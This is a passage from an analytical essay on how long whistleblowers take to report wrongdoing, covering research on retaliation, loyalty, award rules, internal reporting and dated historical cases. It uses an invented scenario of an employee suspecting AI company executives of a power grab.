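| What the 138 predicted for the average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |

The students making predictions had read a detailed description of the situation, but they still overestimated their own willingness to report almost sevenfold and the average student's fourfold.

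Fear of retaliation can't explain much of the gap, because students could report anonymously with one tick of a pen. Those who obeyed tended to say that the experimenter had asked them to, or that it was the task. Most of those who refused made up their minds in the first room and then lost interest in what was around them. Bocchiaro and colleagues suspect that these students may not have thought of doing anything more than refusing. Nine of the 14 who reported had written the message first, so the experimenter would have taken them for willing helpers. The researchers found no difference between the students who reported and the rest on any of the six personality traits they measured, although 14 people is a small sample for detecting one.

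The students had ten minutes alone, and nobody knows how many of those who obeyed would have reported the next day. They also had no job to lose and no history with the man giving the orders. The experiment is a better guide to how far people misjudge themselves than to how many employees would report a crime. If an AI company asked its staff whether they would expose a plot by their own executives, a large majority might sincerely say yes, but their answers would be very weak evidence of what they would do.

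### Fear of retaliation

Intentions are a poor guide to what people do, so it matters whether a study of fear asked about an imaginary case or a real one. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people in total. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to the intention to report than to actual reporting.

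In *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023) list the factors that the meta-analysis linked to actual reporting. Women reported more often than men, as did people with long service, high job satisfaction or good performance. Reports were also more common when the wrongdoing was serious, when the workplace favoured whistleblowing and, oddly, when people thought their supervisors were unsupportive. Each of these links rests on only two to six studies. Fischer and Gollwitzer left out correlations below 0.10, but a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation between people, so some of the remaining links could be very weak.

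Fear of retaliation is missing from that list, though the meta-analysis did link it to weaker intentions. *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) compared real and hypothetical decisions in one survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Similar factors mattered in both, but people underestimated how much the prospect of retaliation would affect a real decision. On this evidence, employees who expect to report wrongdoing despite the risk will probably be less willing to do so than they think.

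A much larger American survey appears to contradict this. In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) analysed a 2010 survey of 42,020 federal employees. Among employees who had seen wrongdoing, those who feared reprisals more were less willing to report wrongdoing in hypothetical cases, but fear did not predict who had reported the wrongdoing they actually saw.

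The conflict may arise because the survey measured people's fear after they had decided whether to report. Someone who reported and then lost a promotion would have good reason to be more afraid than before, while someone who kept quiet and stayed safe might be less afraid. Either change would hide any deterrent effect of fear. The same survey found that people who attached more importance to anonymity and protection from reprisals were less likely to have reported, and wanting those protections probably reflects fear.

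A better test of whether the cost of retaliation affects reporting comes from Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020), who studied large increases in unemployment benefits in the United States. Higher benefits reduce the income a worker loses if she is fired for complaining, but need not change anything else about the complaint. After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. Violations and penalties also increased, so the additional complaints were not all baseless.

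A seminar abstract for *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* estimates that a law that completely stopped whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. If 10 in every 100 witnesses would otherwise have complained to the regulator, the law would raise that to about 14, which is a substantial increase but still leaves about 86 who would not complain.

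The estimate extrapolates from making job loss less costly to eliminating it. It assumes that other forms of retaliation, such as exclusion by colleagues or a lawsuit, would remain. It concerns the number of complaints, so it doesn't show whether people who would have complained anyway did so sooner.

Witnesses can also stay silent because they see no point in speaking. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblowing programmes, or unsure that the regulator would investigate a tip. An employee who thought a regulator would probably ignore her would see little reason to accept even a small risk of dismissal.

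### Loyalty

A witness who reports wrongdoing helps people she may never meet, but often harms her colleagues. Psychologists describe this as a conflict between fairness, meaning concern for people outside one's own group, and loyalty to the people within it. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) found that people who gave fairness more weight relative to loyalty were more willing to report wrongdoing. In an experiment they ran in an online marketplace, prompting people to put fairness above loyalty led to more actual reports.

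Another experiment, by Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman (2016), had the opposite result, according to Dungan and colleagues. Reminding people of their loyalty to a group made them more inclined to report unethical behaviour. Gino lost her tenure at Harvard, and the result needs an independent replication before readers rely on it much. The idea makes some sense, though, because an employee may think that the wrongdoers have betrayed the organisation and that exposing them is loyal.

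Dungan and colleagues used the survey of federal employees to test loyalty against many other influences. The survey covered 3,770 people who had personally seen illegal or wasteful activity in their agency within the past year. Of these, 1,764 had reported it to someone with authority to act and 1,312 had told no one. Dungan and colleagues left out the others, most of whom had told only friends, relatives or co-workers. Among the people they kept, 57% had reported, or odds of about 1.34 to 1.

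They then used a regression, which estimates the effect of each influence while holding the others constant. The last column of the table converts their results into percentages for a witness who starts with the average 57% chance of reporting.

| One point higher on a scale of | Change in the odds of reporting | Chance of reporting, starting from 57% |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others (1 to 5) | +32% | 64% |
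| Importance of anonymity and protection (1 to 5) | −15% | 53% |
| Loyalty (1 to 4) | −12% | 54% |
| Doubts about the evidence or its seriousness (1 to 4) | −17% | 53% |
| Fear of reprisals (1 to 4) | No clear effect | 57% |

Concern for others had the strongest effect of the 14 influences that Dungan and colleagues analysed, but none of them comes close to determining whether someone reports wrongdoing. The effect of loyalty is weaker than the paper's abstract might suggest, and it became statistically marginal once they allowed for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost.

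The loyalty scale also combines worry about harming the agency's reputation, which is a matter of loyalty, with worry about damaging relationships with co-workers or appearing disloyal. Someone who dreads being shunned would score high without caring much about the agency. Part of the measured loyalty may therefore be fear of a kind of retaliation that no law can easily prevent.

People seem not to know what influences their decision to report wrongdoing. In a follow-up with 150 online workers, only concern for others and loyalty predicted a stated willingness to report. But when asked what would matter most, participants rated both well below fear of reprisals and protection from them. The question was again hypothetical, so the results can't show which factors matter in a real case. They do suggest that asking witnesses why they waited won't give a reliable account of the causes.

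Fewer than one in ten of the federal witnesses (359 of 3,770) had told anyone outside their agency, even counting union representatives as outsiders. Of those 359, 272 had also reported inside. Neither loyalty nor concern for others made a clear difference to whether people went outside. Employees who thought their organisation was fair, or whose agency had taught them how to report, were more likely to keep to internal channels. Most of the wrongdoing was waste, such as badly managed programmes, for which an internal report is often enough. These employees might behave differently if they found their own leaders plotting to seize power.

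### Waiting for a larger award

Financial rewards give people a reason to take the risk of reporting. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, tested their effect in a laboratory game. In this kind of game, a manager can break the law to make money for everyone in the organisation at the public's expense, and an employee who reports the manager loses money. They found that rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did little to weaken people's other motives.

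An award tied to the size of a fraud grows with the fraud, so an insider can gain by waiting. Scheetz and Wall describe a False Claims Act whistleblower who first consulted lawyers in 1987, when the damage to the government stood at $13.1 million. He sued in 1990, when it had reached $41.5 million. The case settled in 1994 for $59.5 million, and he received 22.5%, or about $13.4 million, which was more than the entire loss when he first saw a lawyer.

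Under the Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the SEC's whistleblower programme, an award is 10% to 30% of the money the authorities collect, but only if the sanctions exceed $1 million. A whistleblower whose tip leads to sanctions of $990,000 gets nothing. If the sanctions come to $1.1 million and the authorities collect all of it, the award is between $110,000 and $330,000. Someone who thinks a fraud is just under the threshold therefore has a financial reason to let it continue.

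Scheetz and Wall (2019), in *Making Crime Pay*, tested whether people would delay reporting a fraud until it was large enough to qualify for an award. In the first of three stages, they gave office workers and managers a description of a fraud that was either above or below the $1 million threshold, and told some of them about the award programme. They had predicted that people who knew about the awards would be less inclined to delay. Instead, knowing about them seemed to make people more inclined to delay, and managers in particular might hold back a report while the fraud was below the threshold.

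They then interviewed people to find out why. Even some people who had the legal text in front of them were unsure whether the threshold applied to the fraud or to the sanctions. It applies to the sanctions, which include penalties and interest as well as the repayment of illegal profits, so a fraud of less than $1 million may qualify. Some people could therefore be waiting for a threshold they have in effect passed. In the last stage, Scheetz and Wall gave a similar problem to accountants, who were more cautious and tended to see first whether an internal report would work. Across the study, 16 people said they would never report, apparently because they feared dismissal or other retaliation.

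These are statements about imaginary frauds, and the Amsterdam students show that such statements may be a poor guide to what people do. But when people misjudge or misreport their own behaviour, they usually make themselves look better, and a plan to let a fraud grow for money is unflattering. If anything, the study may understate how many people would be tempted.

### How the SEC treats delay

The SEC tries to remove the temptation to wait. A whistleblower must supply information that the agency does not already have, and must do so before its investigators ask for it. Anyone who waits may lose the award to a quicker colleague. The agency can also reduce the award of someone who took unreasonably long to report, and it did so in a fifth of awards in 2015, according to *SEC Whistleblower Program*, a guide by Zuckerman Law, a firm that represents claimants.

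One of the SEC's two 120-day rules protects people who report internally first. If they go to the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats their information as though it had arrived on the day of the internal report. Anna wrote to her compliance office on 10 May. If the matter had been a breach of securities law, she would have had until 7 September to approach the SEC without losing her place to a colleague who reported in the meantime. The rule lets an employee give her company a fair chance to respond, but it also lets her wait nearly four months without penalty.

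The other rule applies to directors, senior executives, auditors and compliance staff, whose job may be to deal with the problem they would be reporting. They generally cannot receive an award until 120 days after they raise the matter with the right people inside the company, or learn that those people already know. There are exceptions, for example if they reasonably believe that an early report is needed to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors. The rule does not forbid them to contact the SEC sooner, but a compliance officer who wants to be sure of an award faces a longer wait than Anna's delay of 80 days. Compliance officers are also among the people most likely to find out about wrongdoing early.

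Beyond these rules, the SEC judges delay case by case. It is harsher on people who did nothing while investors were losing money, who came forward only after hearing of an investigation, or who stood to profit from waiting. In one case that Scheetz and Wall discuss, the SEC considered a whistleblower's delay unreasonable even though it was fairly short. Most of the illegal profit that the wrongdoers had to give up in that case came from misconduct after the whistleblower knew what was happening.

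The Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers, objected to these cuts in *Why Whistleblowers Wait* (2016). It drew on its work with more than 8,000 whistleblowers since 1977 and on a survey answered by 1,366 whistleblowers, support organisations and lawyers. According to Constantine Cannon's summary of the argument, whistleblowers hesitate because they fear retaliation, think reporting would be futile, or want to confirm what they have seen and understand how far it goes. Most then try to fix the problem inside the company, out of loyalty and pride in their work, and the company may stonewall them. When they give up on the company, they still have to learn how the SEC's programme works, find legal protection and build a case.

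On this view, very little delay is calculated, and the Project wanted the SEC to presume every report timely unless it found that the person had delayed deliberately. The Project's reasons are plausible and fit the research on fear. But it campaigns for whistleblowers, and few of them would say in a survey that they had waited for the money. Its claim that money does not motivate them is also hard to reconcile with the laboratory evidence that rewards increase reporting. The two sides are partly talking about different people, since the Project describes whistleblowers in general, while the SEC cuts the awards of a minority.

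The SEC moved some way towards the Project's position in 2020. It had considered presuming that a delay of over 180 days was unreasonable, but decided against a fixed limit. It still thought 180 days would be too long in many cases. It accepts that someone may reasonably take longer if the company is diligently investigating an internal report. It also allows for illness, family circumstances, and the time needed to check the facts or find a lawyer.

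All this suits frauds that last for years. A rule that may treat a delay of several months as reasonable gives insiders no reason to hurry when they have only a few weeks to act.

### Waiting for someone else to go first

A witness may also wait because her account would be more convincing if someone else backed it up. Lee and Suen (2020) model this problem mathematically in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*. They had sexual misconduct in mind, where there is often no hard evidence and a false accuser has as much to gain from being believed as a real victim. Because offenders tend to offend again, a real victim has more reason than a liar to expect that other people will come forward with similar accounts, which makes her more willing to speak.

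The model also accounts for delay. A victim who doubts that anyone will believe her can keep quiet until another accusation appears, when it is safer to add her own. The public has reason to trust these later accusations less, since a liar could have waited for the same opportunity.

The same problem can arise between colleagues. Suppose that Anna and Ben each have a piece of evidence against the executives, and that a lone report has a 20% chance of success while two together have a 70% chance. Each of them values success at 10 and puts the cost of a failed report at 5. The value of a report to the person making it is then:

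one report: 0.20 × 10 − 0.80 × 5 = −2

two reports: 0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × 5 = 5.5

Anna and Ben would gladly report together, but neither wants to report alone. If *p* is the chance that Ben will follow her, Anna gains from going first only if 5.5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* must be above about 27%. In the invented case she does not know that Ben has seen anything, so she would put the chance much lower. Even if she knew, she might prefer to let him take the risk of going first, and he might prefer the same of her.

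Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed a solution in *Information Escrows*. In an escrow, a neutral third party holds something until a condition is met. Here Anna would deposit a sealed, dated report, and the third party would pass it to the authorities only once someone else had deposited a report about the same people. If Ben never deposits one, nobody reads Anna's, and in the example above her deposit is worth 0 to her. If he does, the authorities receive both reports together, and her deposit is worth 5.5. Making a deposit is therefore never worse for her than staying silent.

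A sealed report may not be better than an immediate one. It does nothing until a second report arrives, and Anna may feel in the meantime that she has done her duty. If she is the only witness, it will stay sealed for good. The third party also has to recognise a match. Anna would describe hidden training runs and Ben a strange request to a contractor, so their reports would look unrelated unless the system compared the executives' names. Everyone would also have to trust the third party, because a leak would warn the executives and expose the people who reported them.

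If there is little time to stop a plot, the escrow would at least need a time limit. Anna could ask for her report to go to the regulator after ten days, even if no one had matched it. Someone else might report in that time, but agreeing to the limit would still take some courage, because she would be accepting in advance the risk of reporting alone, which the escrow was supposed to remove.

### Reporting now or gathering more evidence

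Gathering better evidence is probably the most respectable reason to wait. Suppose that on 12 April a regulator would have a 30% chance of acting on what Anna knows. If she spends a week copying documents, the chance rises to 45%. It reaches 55% after two weeks, 65% after four and 70% after eight. The gains shrink because she finds the most useful documents first.

The window may close while she is still copying, and she cannot tell whether it has. The chance that her report works is the chance that the regulator would act on it multiplied by the chance that the window is still open. If an open window has a fixed chance *h* of closing each week, the chance that it is still open after *t* weeks is (1 − *h*)^*t*.

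| Anna reports after | Window never closes | 20% chance of closing each week | 40% chance of closing each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 week | 45% | 36% | 27% |
| 2 weeks | 55% | 35% | 20% |
| 4 weeks | 65% | 27% | 8% |
| 8 weeks | 70% | 12% | 1% |

With no deadline, she does best to wait the full eight weeks. If the window for reporting has a 20% chance of closing each week, waiting one week is the best of these options. At 40%, she should report at once, though her evidence is the same in all three cases.

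Waiting another week is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of action by more than 1 ÷ (1 − *h*). Her first week of copying raises that chance from 30% to 45%, a factor of 1.5. That is enough if *h* is 20%, where the threshold is 1.25, but not if *h* is 40%, where it is about 1.67. Few witnesses could estimate *h*, but they could still ask whether another week would make their case 50% stronger, and whether they think the plan will probably still be unfinished by then.

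A frightened witness who puts off her report for a month to strengthen it may never report at all, even if she gathers excellent evidence. Suppose Anna values success at 100 and puts the harm from reporting, in lost work and broken friendships, at 20 whether or not the report succeeds. With a 40% weekly chance of closing, reporting at once is worth 30 − 20 = 10 to her. Reporting is worth 7 after a week, roughly nothing after two weeks and −12 after four, when she would be better off keeping quiet.

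Anna could report what she knows on 12 April and still send more documents as she finds them. A regulator with the power to demand records may also obtain files she could never have copied safely. An early report would be a mistake if a weak first account led the regulator to dismiss her later ones, or if the first questions from outside prompted the executives to destroy the evidence or speed up their plan.

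## Reporting inside the organisation first

On 12 April, Anna came to believe that her company's executives were plotting something, and she could have gone to a regulator then. Like most people who report wrongdoing, she told someone at work first. Her two attempts to raise the matter internally took 35 of her 80 days, longer than any other stage.

The most detailed evidence on this stage comes from the British advice line that Vandekerckhove and Phillips studied. Its records show whom callers had told, in what order and with what result. They give the number of attempts but not how long each one took, so any estimate of duration has to come from other sources.

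### Who people tell

Public Concern at Work, a British charity, ran an advice line for people who had seen wrongdoing at work. Its advisers explained how to raise a concern without losing the protection of British law, and kept notes in case the person rang back. They did not investigate complaints. Vandekerckhove and Phillips coded the notes on 1,000 cases from August 2009 to December 2010. In 132 cases the caller had only said they intended to raise a concern. The other 868 callers had raised theirs at least once, 484 of them at least twice, 142 at least three times and 22 four times. The researchers did not code attempts after the fourth.

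| Person or body told | First attempt (868) | Second (484) | Third (142) | Fourth (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 52% | 14% | 4% | 0% |
| Higher management | 22% | 33% | 16% | 9% |
| The wrongdoer | 7% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Audit, compliance or hotline | 4% | 10% | 14% | 9% |
| Formal grievance procedure | 4% | 14% | 25% | 27% |
| **All internal** | **90%** | **72%** | **60%** | **45%** |
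| Trade union | 2% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Regulator | 4% | 11% | 20% | 18% |
| Other outsiders | 5% | 13% | 16% | 32% |

If a union counts as internal, 91% of first attempts to report were internal, compared with 76% of second attempts, 64% of third attempts and half of fourth attempts. Within the organisation, callers moved from their line manager to higher management and then to audit or compliance. Vandekerckhove and Phillips think that people look for a more independent listener each time, and that an outsider is the most independent one available. The growing use of grievance procedures is a bad sign, because these are meant for employees' complaints about their own treatment and leave the employee to prove the case.

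Vandekerckhove and Phillips conclude that people generally make two or three internal attempts before reporting outside, if they do so at all. But the callers in their sample who did go outside often seem to have gone sooner. Of the 252 external reports, 190 (75%) were the caller's first or second attempt, so they followed at most one internal attempt. For 93 callers, the last recorded report was to a regulator. Eighteen of them had gone there directly, 39 had told one manager first, and only five had gone to their line manager, then higher management, then the regulator.

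These counts can't show when people give up, because the notes end with the last call. Someone who rang after one failed attempt, then made two more without ringing back, would be counted as having made only one. The sample also leans towards failed attempts, and it contains few people like Anna, since about 1% of the callers worked in science or technology and nearly 30% in health or care.

Surveys that did not depend on people asking for help show the same preference for starting inside. According to Vandekerckhove and Phillips, Donkin and colleagues' two surveys of Australian public servants found that 97% of whistleblowing began inside the organisation and 90% stayed there. Whistleblowers made an average of 1.9 attempts in one survey and 4.3 in the other, but the two surveys recorded the sequence differently. In the Norwegian public sector, Skivenes and Trygstad found that 36% of whistleblowers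 had to report again because nobody had fixed or explained the problem.

The Australian 90% includes both people whose employer dealt with the problem and people who got no response and dropped the matter, so it is not a success rate.

### What happens after each attempt

Callers to the advice line most often said that nothing happened after they raised a concern. The next table shows the share of callers who were hopeful after an attempt, meaning that the wrongdoing had stopped or they trusted the investigation into it. The number of cases is in brackets.

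| Person or body told | Hopeful after first attempt | Hopeful after second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 11% (349) | 14% (50) |
| Higher management | 20% (153) | 13% (113) |
| Audit, compliance or hotline | 38% (21) | 31% (26) |
| Regulator | 53% (19) | 59% (32) |
| Police, professional body or charity | 64% (14) | 53% (32) |
| All recipients | 16% (639) | 25% (288) |

Outsiders did best, but the figure for regulators at the first attempt is 10 out of 19. Most of the hopeful callers were also still waiting for an outcome. Of the 32 who went to a regulator at the second attempt, only two said the wrongdoing had stopped.

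Reporting inside the organisation first may make a regulator more attentive. Of callers who went to the regulator on their first attempt, 42% said it had done nothing, compared with 31% of those who went on their second attempt and 28% on their third. With so few cases, the differences could easily be due to chance.

Only 331 of the 868 callers mentioned how management had treated them after the first attempt. Of these, 29% had lost their jobs, 31% had suffered some other formal punishment, such as suspension or demotion, and 7% had received support. The share dismissed rose to 37% among those who described the response to a second attempt and 44% for a third. These percentages exclude callers who mentioned no response. Dismissals after the first attempt come to about 11% of all callers.

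The rise does not prove that persistence gets people fired, because someone who has had to complain three times probably works for a worse employer than someone who complained once. Public Concern at Work's *Whistleblowing*, an earlier report on the same cases with slightly different counts, found fewer dismissals among people who had gone to a regulator, with 16% dismissed at the second attempt, against 29% for second attempts in general.

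Dismissal can delay a report as well as hurt the person making it. If the company had fired Anna in May, she would have lost access to the bills, the log and the file, and would have had to persuade a regulator with whatever she had already copied.

Retaliation can also lead people to report outside the organisation. Rothschild and Miethe found that it convinced the whistleblowers they interviewed that they had been right. The whistleblowers then wanted to clear their names as well as stop the wrongdoing.

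A wrongdoer might therefore delay an outside report by treating the insider politely. If the executives in Anna's company thanked her, opened a review and let it run for two months, she would have no mistreatment to be angry about and a plausible reason to keep waiting. Rothschild and Miethe recruited through a support group, so they probably met few people whose employer had thanked them and done nothing.

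### Why people start inside

Most people seem to report inside first because they expect it to work. Some of the callers went back to higher management after it had failed them once, or after trying the compliance office. Vandekerckhove and Phillips take this as a sign of how long people keep assuming that those in charge mean well. Loyalty probably also helps to keep them reporting inside.

The first report may not feel like whistleblowing. An engineer who asks her manager about odd entries in a bill is doing her job. Vandekerckhove and Phillips describe a study of Guido Strack, a European Commission whistleblower who began to think of himself as one only after he had tried several times to question breaches of a supplier's contract internally. A first report is easier to make when it feels like an ordinary question. But someone who doesn't realise she is blowing the whistle has no reason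 to save the evidence or see a lawyer before she alerts anyone.

A lawyer might still advise her to report internally first. In its Whistleblower Directive, the European Union (2024) requires member states to encourage internal reporting first when the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments meet, argued that internal reports help resolve risks early and prevent unjustified damage to reputations.

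The Directive encourages people to report internally first but does not require it. It protects those who go straight to a public authority, as long as they reasonably believe that their information is true and concerns a breach the Directive covers. American securities law also lets people approach the SEC first, though its 120-day rule means they lose little by reporting to the company before that.

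### How long an internal round takes

A round of internal reporting ends when the organisation answers or the witness stops waiting. The closest measure of its length is the time employers take to close a case after receiving a report. NAVEX put the median at 28 days in 2025, up from 21 the year before. Like its other figures, this is a median across organisations. In one in ten organisations, the typical case took 88 days or more.

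NAVEX's *Case closure times are increasing* gives median case closure times of 26 days for North America, 34 for South America, and 51 for both Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. The European median was 18 days higher a year earlier, according to NAVEX's regional report.

Closure times also vary by type of allegation. The median was 68 days for bribery and corruption, 40 for accounting and 35 for retaliation. Reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property were closed fastest, in 16 days. Employers evidently can act faster when they see an emergency, but 16 days is still a long time if the danger is real.

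The date a case closes is only a rough guide to when the reporter gets an answer. The employer may reply well before closing the case, or close it and tell the reporter nothing. In 2025, 15% to 25% of the cases in each category closed on the day they arrived, but NAVEX warns that many of these had moved to another department, which was still working on them. Reporters usually try their line manager first, and that conversation could also be over within an hour.

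European law sets an outer limit on the wait. Under the Directive, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. They must acknowledge a report within 7 days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it, or of the end of the 7 days if they never do. An insider could therefore wait about 98 days for feedback. The feedback does not have to be a solution, so a company could meet the deadline by describing an unfinished investigation.

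The table shows the total time for two rounds of equal length, with Anna's two rounds for comparison. The last column shows the chance that an outside report would still be in time if the window had a 20% chance of closing each week, as in an earlier example.

| Basis for the length of a round | Two rounds | Chance that the window is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's 14 and 21 days | 35 days | 33% |
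| North American median, 26 days | 52 days | 19% |
| South American median, 34 days | 68 days | 11% |
| European and Asia-Pacific median, 51 days | 102 days | 4% |
| Longest wait under the Directive, about 98 days | 196 days | 0.2% |

The totals are only illustrations, because nobody knows whether a second round usually takes as long as the first. They also leave out any days the witness spends deciding whether to try again. The callers who reached a regulator often made just one internal attempt, so half of each total may be closer to what many people go through.

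A witness can shorten the wait by setting her own deadlines before she speaks to anyone. If Anna had given her manager three days and the compliance office a week, she would have finished both rounds in 10 days, with a 73% chance that the window was still open. She might have had to report outside the organisation before the compliance office had looked at the matter properly. But she would not have had to decide, each time someone asked her to wait longer, whether the request was honest.

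The European Union also allows for emergencies. Normally, the Directive protects a person who goes public only if they first reported to an authority, whether or not they had also reported internally, and saw no appropriate action in time. An authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. Someone who reported internally and then to an authority could therefore wait about 190 days before going public, or about 280 if the authority took six months. They may go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They may also do so if reporting to an authority would carry a risk of retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is involved.

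A secret attempt to seize power seems to fit the first exception very well. But a witness would have to judge alone, and early, whether a court would later find her grounds reasonable. The breach would also have to fall under one of the laws that the Directive covers, which is a separate question for staff at AI companies.

### When the leaders are the wrongdoers

In every figure so far, the worst an internal report can do is waste time. If the people in charge are behind the wrongdoing, the report may also alert them that someone has noticed.

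The wrongdoer outranked the caller in 72% of the advice-line cases, although this could mean either a ward manager or a chief executive. Vandekerckhove and Phillips also describe a study by Dworkin and Baucus of 33 court cases in which employers had fired whistleblowers. The employees who had reported inside usually failed to stop the wrongdoing, partly because most of them had told managers who were involved in it. Their employers tended to fire them immediately, whereas those who reported outside kept their jobs for a while. Because the study covered only whistleblowers who had been fired, it cannot show how often reporting to a manager involved in the wrongdoing leads to dismissal.

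Reporting internally can fail even for senior insiders. Michael Woodford, the chief executive of the Japanese company Olympus, discovered payments to obscure companies in the Cayman Islands. He raised them with his executive team and then with the board, and lost his post. Some shareholders were more receptive and demanded an investigation.

In the invented case, Anna's manager promised to ask around, and one question to the wrong person could have alerted the executives. They could have known about her suspicions from 26 April, 45 days before the regulator received her report. In that time they could have deleted the file, given the training runs an innocent label in the log, taken away her access or brought the plan forward. They could also have looked for others who might talk, such as Ben and Chloe.

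A confidential hotline offers less protection against this than it seems to. Of the 66 callers whose last recorded report was to an audit, compliance or hotline channel, only 12 had gone there first. The others had generally told a manager already, so at least one person could guess who had made the confidential report. Anna made the same mistake, and the order of her two reports may have mattered more than their wording.

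Whether an internal report is worth the risk depends largely on how much damage a warning would do. Suppose that on 10 May, when Anna wrote to the compliance office, a regulator would have had a 45% chance of stopping the plan. If the executives had heard about her complaint first and cleaned up the evidence, the chance would have fallen to 15%. Let *q* be the chance that the compliance office stops the plan itself, and assume that if it fails, the executives always find out. Going inside first then works with probability

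*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.15

This is better than 45% only if *q* is above about 35% (0.30 ÷ 0.85). If the warning did less harm and left the regulator with a 35% chance, *q* would only need to be above about 15%. If she could trust the compliance office to keep her complaint secret, the only drawback of trying it first would be the delay.

Advice-line callers who first went to a compliance office or similar channel were hopeful in 38% of cases, which looks close to the break-even point. But being hopeful about an investigation is very different from seeing the plan stopped, and probably few of those callers were complaining about the people who appointed the head of compliance. On the other hand, people call an advice line because they have problems, so compliance offices in general may do better than 38%.

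### Why the inside can still be the better choice

A board can sometimes act much faster than any regulator. If the board believes Anna, it can suspend the executives and cut off their access to the computers the same afternoon. A regulator has to work out who she is, whether it has the power to intervene and what an unlogged training run means. The European Union gives companies three months to provide feedback on a report, and gives its authorities three months or sometimes six.

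An internal check can also show quickly that nothing is wrong. Someone with the right access could establish within an hour that the unexplained runs belonged to a secret but lawful product. Employers confirm fewer than half of the reports they receive, so if insiders always went outside first, regulators would receive many complaints that a colleague could have cleared up, and innocent people would be investigated.

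Some evidence suggests that internal reports work about as well as external ones. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite three field studies of American federal employees and North American auditors, in which Miceli and Near found no significant difference in effectiveness between the two. Public Concern at Work learned the final outcome in only 62 of its 1,000 cases, but the wrongdoing had stopped in half of those 62, even though the sample over-represents failures. No study seems to have compared how long the two routes take, so the Council's claim that internal reports resolve risks early is plausible but untested.

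All of this depends on finding a recipient who can stop the plan and has no part in it. Witnesses usually choose their line manager, who at most companies has too little power, and the compliance office may answer to the people under suspicion. Directors who don't work for the company are a better choice, if the witness can reach them without going through the chief executive's office. A board can still side against the person who brings it bad news, as happened to Woodford.

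Anna could also have reported to the regulator and the board on the same day. The board would still have had a chance to act quickly, and the regulator would already have had a copy of her evidence if the executives started deleting files. But she would have exposed the company to an outside investigation before it had a chance to explain itself, which most employees try to avoid by going to their manager.

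## Cases with known dates, from hours to years

Investigators and reporters have dated a few famous cases closely enough to show how the time was spent. In the nine cases below, the window ranged from one night to several decades. The last column of the table shows whether the window was still open when someone first reported outside the organisation.

| Case | First signs | First report inside | First report outside | Publication or official action | Window still open? |
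|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger launch | 27 January 1986 (freezing forecast) | 27 January | None before launch | Shuttle destroyed, 28 January 1986 | No |
| Martial law in South Korea | 1 December 2024 (one general) | 3 December, by some ministers' account | 6 December | Parliament voted it down, 4 December 2024 | No, except for impeachment |
| Trump's call to Georgia | 2 January 2021 | None needed | 3 January | Recording published, 3 January 2021 | Yes, by three days |
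| Jeffrey Clark's draft letter | 24 December 2020 | 28 December | None known before 6 January | Press report, 22 January 2021 | No, but officials had stopped the plan |
| Trump's call to Ukraine | After 25 July 2019 | By 12 August | 9 September | Complaint released, 26 September 2019 | Probably |
| Facebook's internal research | 2019–20 | No clear date | Late 2020 | First articles, September 2021 | Yes, for later harm |
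| Pentagon Papers | By 1969 | No clear date | November 1969 | First article, 13 June 1971 | Partly, as the war went on |
| Mortgages at Citigroup | 2006 | 2006 | 2008 | Government rescue, 2008 | Yes, by about three months |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 1966 | 1966 | 1972 | First article, 25 July 1972 | Only for the surviving men |

### One night: the Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol built the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttles. On 27 January 1986, less than a day before the next launch, its engineers learned that the night would be freezing. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the joints of each booster, and the engineers feared that the cold would leave the rubber too stiff to seal. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failed joint could kill a crew.

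At about 8:45 that evening, the engineers told NASA in a conference call that it should not launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. NASA officials challenged their data. Thiokol's managers broke off to talk among themselves, overruled the engineers, and told NASA at around 11 pm to go ahead. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

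The engineers saw the danger, agreed among themselves, and objected within hours to the people making the decision, so slow recognition or reluctance to speak can't explain this outcome. After they lost the argument, about twelve and a half hours remained before the launch, mostly overnight, and nobody took the objection outside the two organisations. NASA's most senior launch officials, who could have stopped the countdown, never heard about it. The engineers also had no proof that the seals would fail, only a worrying pattern from earlier flights, so a reporter or member of Congress called that night would have had no way to judge the warning.

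### Six hours: martial law in South Korea

On 3 December 2024, at about 10:25 pm, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, and soldiers moved on South Korea's National Assembly. Some members climbed fences to get in. At about 1 am, all 190 members present voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it around three and a half hours later.

At least one general had known in advance. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the army's special forces, told parliament the following week that he had learned of the plan on 1 December. Yoon told several ministers shortly before his broadcast. Some say they objected, but none warned the public. Opposition politicians had claimed since the summer that the government was preparing for martial law, but they had no document to prove it, and the government dismissed the claim.

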